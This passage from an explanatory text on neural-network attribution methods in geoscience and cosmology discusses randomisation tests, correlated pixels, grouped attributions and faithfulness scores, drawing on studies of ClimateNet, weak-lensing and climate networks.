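Choosing a correctly classified example helps only partly, because its map may still explain a decision made for poor reasons. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and the network either recognises the class or picks one at random. If its accuracy is 62 percent, it recognises 43 percent of the samples and picks at random for the other 57 percent, getting a third of those right. Lucky picks then make up 19 of every 62 correct answers, or almost a third. Real networks do not divide so neatly between recognition and random choice.

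The noise in the Integrated Gradients map could therefore have come from the network. With only 2,370 training samples, the network may have learned to respond to accidental details scattered over the image, and a faithful map would show them. For the frames, Mamalakis and colleagues generated 450,000 training images to avoid this ambiguity. They consider it fair to compare a map with the known answer only if the network has learned the task almost perfectly.

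Low accuracy is a reason to make attribution maps if the goal is to repair the network, especially for images on which it makes errors, but anyone hoping to learn about the atmosphere has reason to improve the network first.

A network can forecast accurately even when its attributions differ from those calculated from the true physical equations. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, and it explained 99.99 percent of the variance in its test data. Because they knew the system's equations, they could apply the Integrated Gradients formula to the true gradients as well as to the network's. The two sets of attributions could differ most where the network's forecasts were best. The system has only three input variables, so the experiment does not show how large such differences are for images.

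### A randomisation test on maps of dark matter

The ClimateNet maps are legible, but their smoothness may come from the method. Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) checked this for a cosmology network in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*. The gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' images, an effect called weak lensing. Astronomers use it to make convergence maps, which show where there is more or less matter than average. The network takes simulated convergence maps of 512 by 512 pixels and estimates the average density of matter in the universe and how strongly that matter clumps.

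The network has 18 convolutional layers. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues applied seven methods to it, then replaced all its weights with random ones and applied them again. The table gives the correlations between the two maps for one example. A value near zero means that the map depends on what the network has learned:

| Method | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.002 | −0.001 |
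| Gradient times input | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, epsilon rule | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.152 | −0.025 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 0.463 | 0.173 |
| Deconvolution | −0.731 | −0.675 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.882 | 0.989 |

Deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation and the alpha-beta rule produced the most attractive maps, with high values on visible concentrations of matter, but the Deep Taylor map was almost the same for a random network. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues kept only the first two methods in the table because the others showed statistically significant correlations. That criterion is too strict for the epsilon rule, because with 262,144 pixels even a correlation of −0.011 is significant, though far too small to matter.

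The result casts doubt on the clearest ClimateNet maps. Mamalakis and colleagues note that, in ReLU networks, Deep Taylor decomposition is equivalent to the positive-only rule for relevance propagation, which their combined rule uses in the convolutional layers. The combined rule's map of the atmospheric rivers may still be right, but a randomisation test would show how much of the pattern depends on the trained weights.

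With the two gradient methods, Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues measured how the squared map values were distributed between dense and empty regions:

| Simulated maps | Region | Plain gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Less matter than average | 86% | 83% |
| With realistic noise | Less matter than average | 13% | 2% |
| With realistic noise | Strong peaks, over 3 standard deviations | 36% | 68% |

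They concluded that the network gets most of its information from empty regions when the maps are clean and from dense regions when noise hides the faint detail. The two methods agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. Multiplying by the input explains part of the difference, because it makes the squared attribution at a pixel of 4 standard deviations 16 times as large as at a pixel of 1 standard deviation with the same gradient.

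In a separate check that supports the conclusion, the network's estimates correlated more strongly with counts of high peaks when the maps contained noise. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues did not flatten the peaks or the empty regions to see which change affected the estimates more. They looked at Integrated Gradients on only a few maps, where its results resembled those of the gradient methods, and did not use occlusion.

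### When neighbouring pixels carry the same information

Temperature, wind and magnetic field usually change little from one pixel to the next. The lensing maps are an extreme case because researchers smooth them with a Gaussian blur that has a standard deviation of 1 arcminute, while each pixel is 0.41 arcminutes wide. This blur would give adjacent pixels a correlation of 0.96 even if the original map were pure noise.

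Such pixels leave a network free to choose among them. Suppose two neighbours always have the same value x, and the quantity to predict is 2x. The four networks below all predict it perfectly. The table gives their attributions for x = 1 with a zero baseline, which are the same for Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1:

| Network computes | First pixel | Second pixel | Both pixels together |
|---|---|---|---|
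| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5x₁ − 3x₂ | 5 | −3 | 2 |

Every map is faithful to its own network, but none shows which pixel matters more physically. The last network's map is speckled, with a large positive value next to a large negative one. The two pixels' values add up to 2 for every network, so their sum is the only attribution in the table that describes both the task and the network.

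If two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, a network that uses the wrong one can still explain 98 percent of the variance in the target. Accuracy is therefore little help in determining which pixel the network learned to use.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured the effect with variants of the sea surface temperature benchmark, where the true contribution of each of the 460 cells is known. They used nine correlation strengths and four training set sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination they trained ten fully connected networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all.

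Contrary to expectation, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the attributions and the truth. With 1,000 training maps, the average even rose at first, perhaps because more uniform maps made the task easier. But agreement also became more variable, and at high correlations some attribution maps matched the truth closely while others matched it poorly. With a million training maps, nearly all matched it well at every correlation strength.

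Either the networks or the explanations could have caused the spread. To find out which, Krell and colleagues set 50 random cells to zero at a time and compared the change in the output with the sum of the cells' attributions. The resulting faithfulness scores hardly changed as the correlation increased. They concluded that the networks had learned different functions and that the maps described those functions about equally well.

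The experiment also suggests a way to check maps when the true contributions are unknown. Maps from the ten networks agreed with one another most on the samples where they best matched the true contributions. A researcher can therefore train the same network several times and distrust details that change between runs. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a detail is correct, however, because all the runs can learn the same misleading cue, as they might with the size of the frame in the flare data.

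### Attributions for groups of pixels

The obvious remedy is to report one value for each group of similar pixels. Krell and colleagues did this with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, using squares from 1 by 1 to 8 by 8 cells. Agreement with the ground truth rose sharply between single cells and 2 by 2 squares, which means that much of the disagreement came from assigning credit to the wrong cell among close neighbours.

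Adding up the values of single cells worked as well as treating each square as one unit. Anyone with an Integrated Gradients map can sum it over small squares without running the network again, and the total still satisfies completeness. But the target in this experiment has no interactions between cells. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels from the first layer on, so the two procedures can give different results for them.

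FogNet is a three-dimensional convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, a 2023 study of the network, reports that explanations depend heavily on how one groups the data and that relying on a single grouping is misleading. Krell and colleagues recall that some groupings led to opposite accounts of what the network was doing. The 2023 study recommends comparing several groupings, which can also reveal the scale of the patterns the network has learned.

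Patch occlusion is a form of grouped attribution. Covering both pixels in the example above gives 2 for all four networks, while covering a single pixel gives four different values. Covering only one pixel of a matching pair also creates an input that never occurs in the data, whereas covering both does not. In smooth physical fields, a patch about as wide as the distance over which pixels resemble each other therefore loses little information about the physics, but it does lose information about the particular network, including faults such as the opposing weights of 5 and −3.

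### Faithfulness scores for climate and weather maps

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness in *Finding the right XAI method*. Their networks take a 95 by 144 cell map of annual mean temperature from a climate simulation and estimate the map's decade. One network is fully connected, and the other has a single convolutional layer. An input value of zero represents the average temperature at that cell, and Integrated Gradients used an all-zero baseline.

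They measured faithfulness with ROAD and with a correlation test like the one that Krell and colleagues used, then compared each method with a random map. For ROAD, the skill of a method is

skill = 1 − (area under its removal curve) / (area under the curve for a random map)

so a skill of 0.6 means that the area is 40 percent of the random map's. On the fully connected network, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation came out best, with skills of up to about 0.6. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were less faithful by these tests, as one would expect of methods that measure sensitivity.

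Integrated Gradients again did well on the convolutional network, though not significantly better than gradient times input. The combined rule for relevance propagation scored lower than both, the reverse of its result on the frames. Bommer and colleagues conclude that the rule loses some faithfulness in producing simpler and more stable maps. ROAD usually fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, which should favour smooth maps over scattered ones, so that bias does not explain the low score.

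The depth of the networks may explain why Integrated Gradients did well here and produced only noise on ClimateNet. Gradients are unlikely to shatter in a network with a single convolutional layer, like the one used here, but the ClimateNet network has eight. Bommer and colleagues did not include occlusion, so their ranking does not show whether it would have been more faithful than Integrated Gradients.

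The study also checked whether the maps highlighted a patch of the North Atlantic known to cool while the rest of the world warms. No method concentrated its highest values there. The region may have been the wrong size, or the networks may have relied on other places. This comparison could not distinguish between these explanations, whereas the removal tests at least measured the networks' own responses.

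Work on weather forecasting has begun to include such tests. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) explains a network that predicts rain from radar images one hour ahead. It compares attribution methods by deleting the highest-ranked part of the input and measuring how much the forecast deteriorates. It then interprets the maps in meteorological terms. For example, high values at the edge of the radar's range probably reflect storms moving in from outside. This is plausible and could be tested by blanking the edge and checking whether the forecast misses those storms.

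*GeoXplain* (2026) presents software for viewing attribution maps of global weather models alongside fields such as temperature and humidity. A forecaster can use it to check whether the attributions change with altitude or remain stable as the model feeds its own forecasts back in as inputs. The software displays attributions calculated by separate programs, so a clear image is not evidence that the attribution method is faithful.
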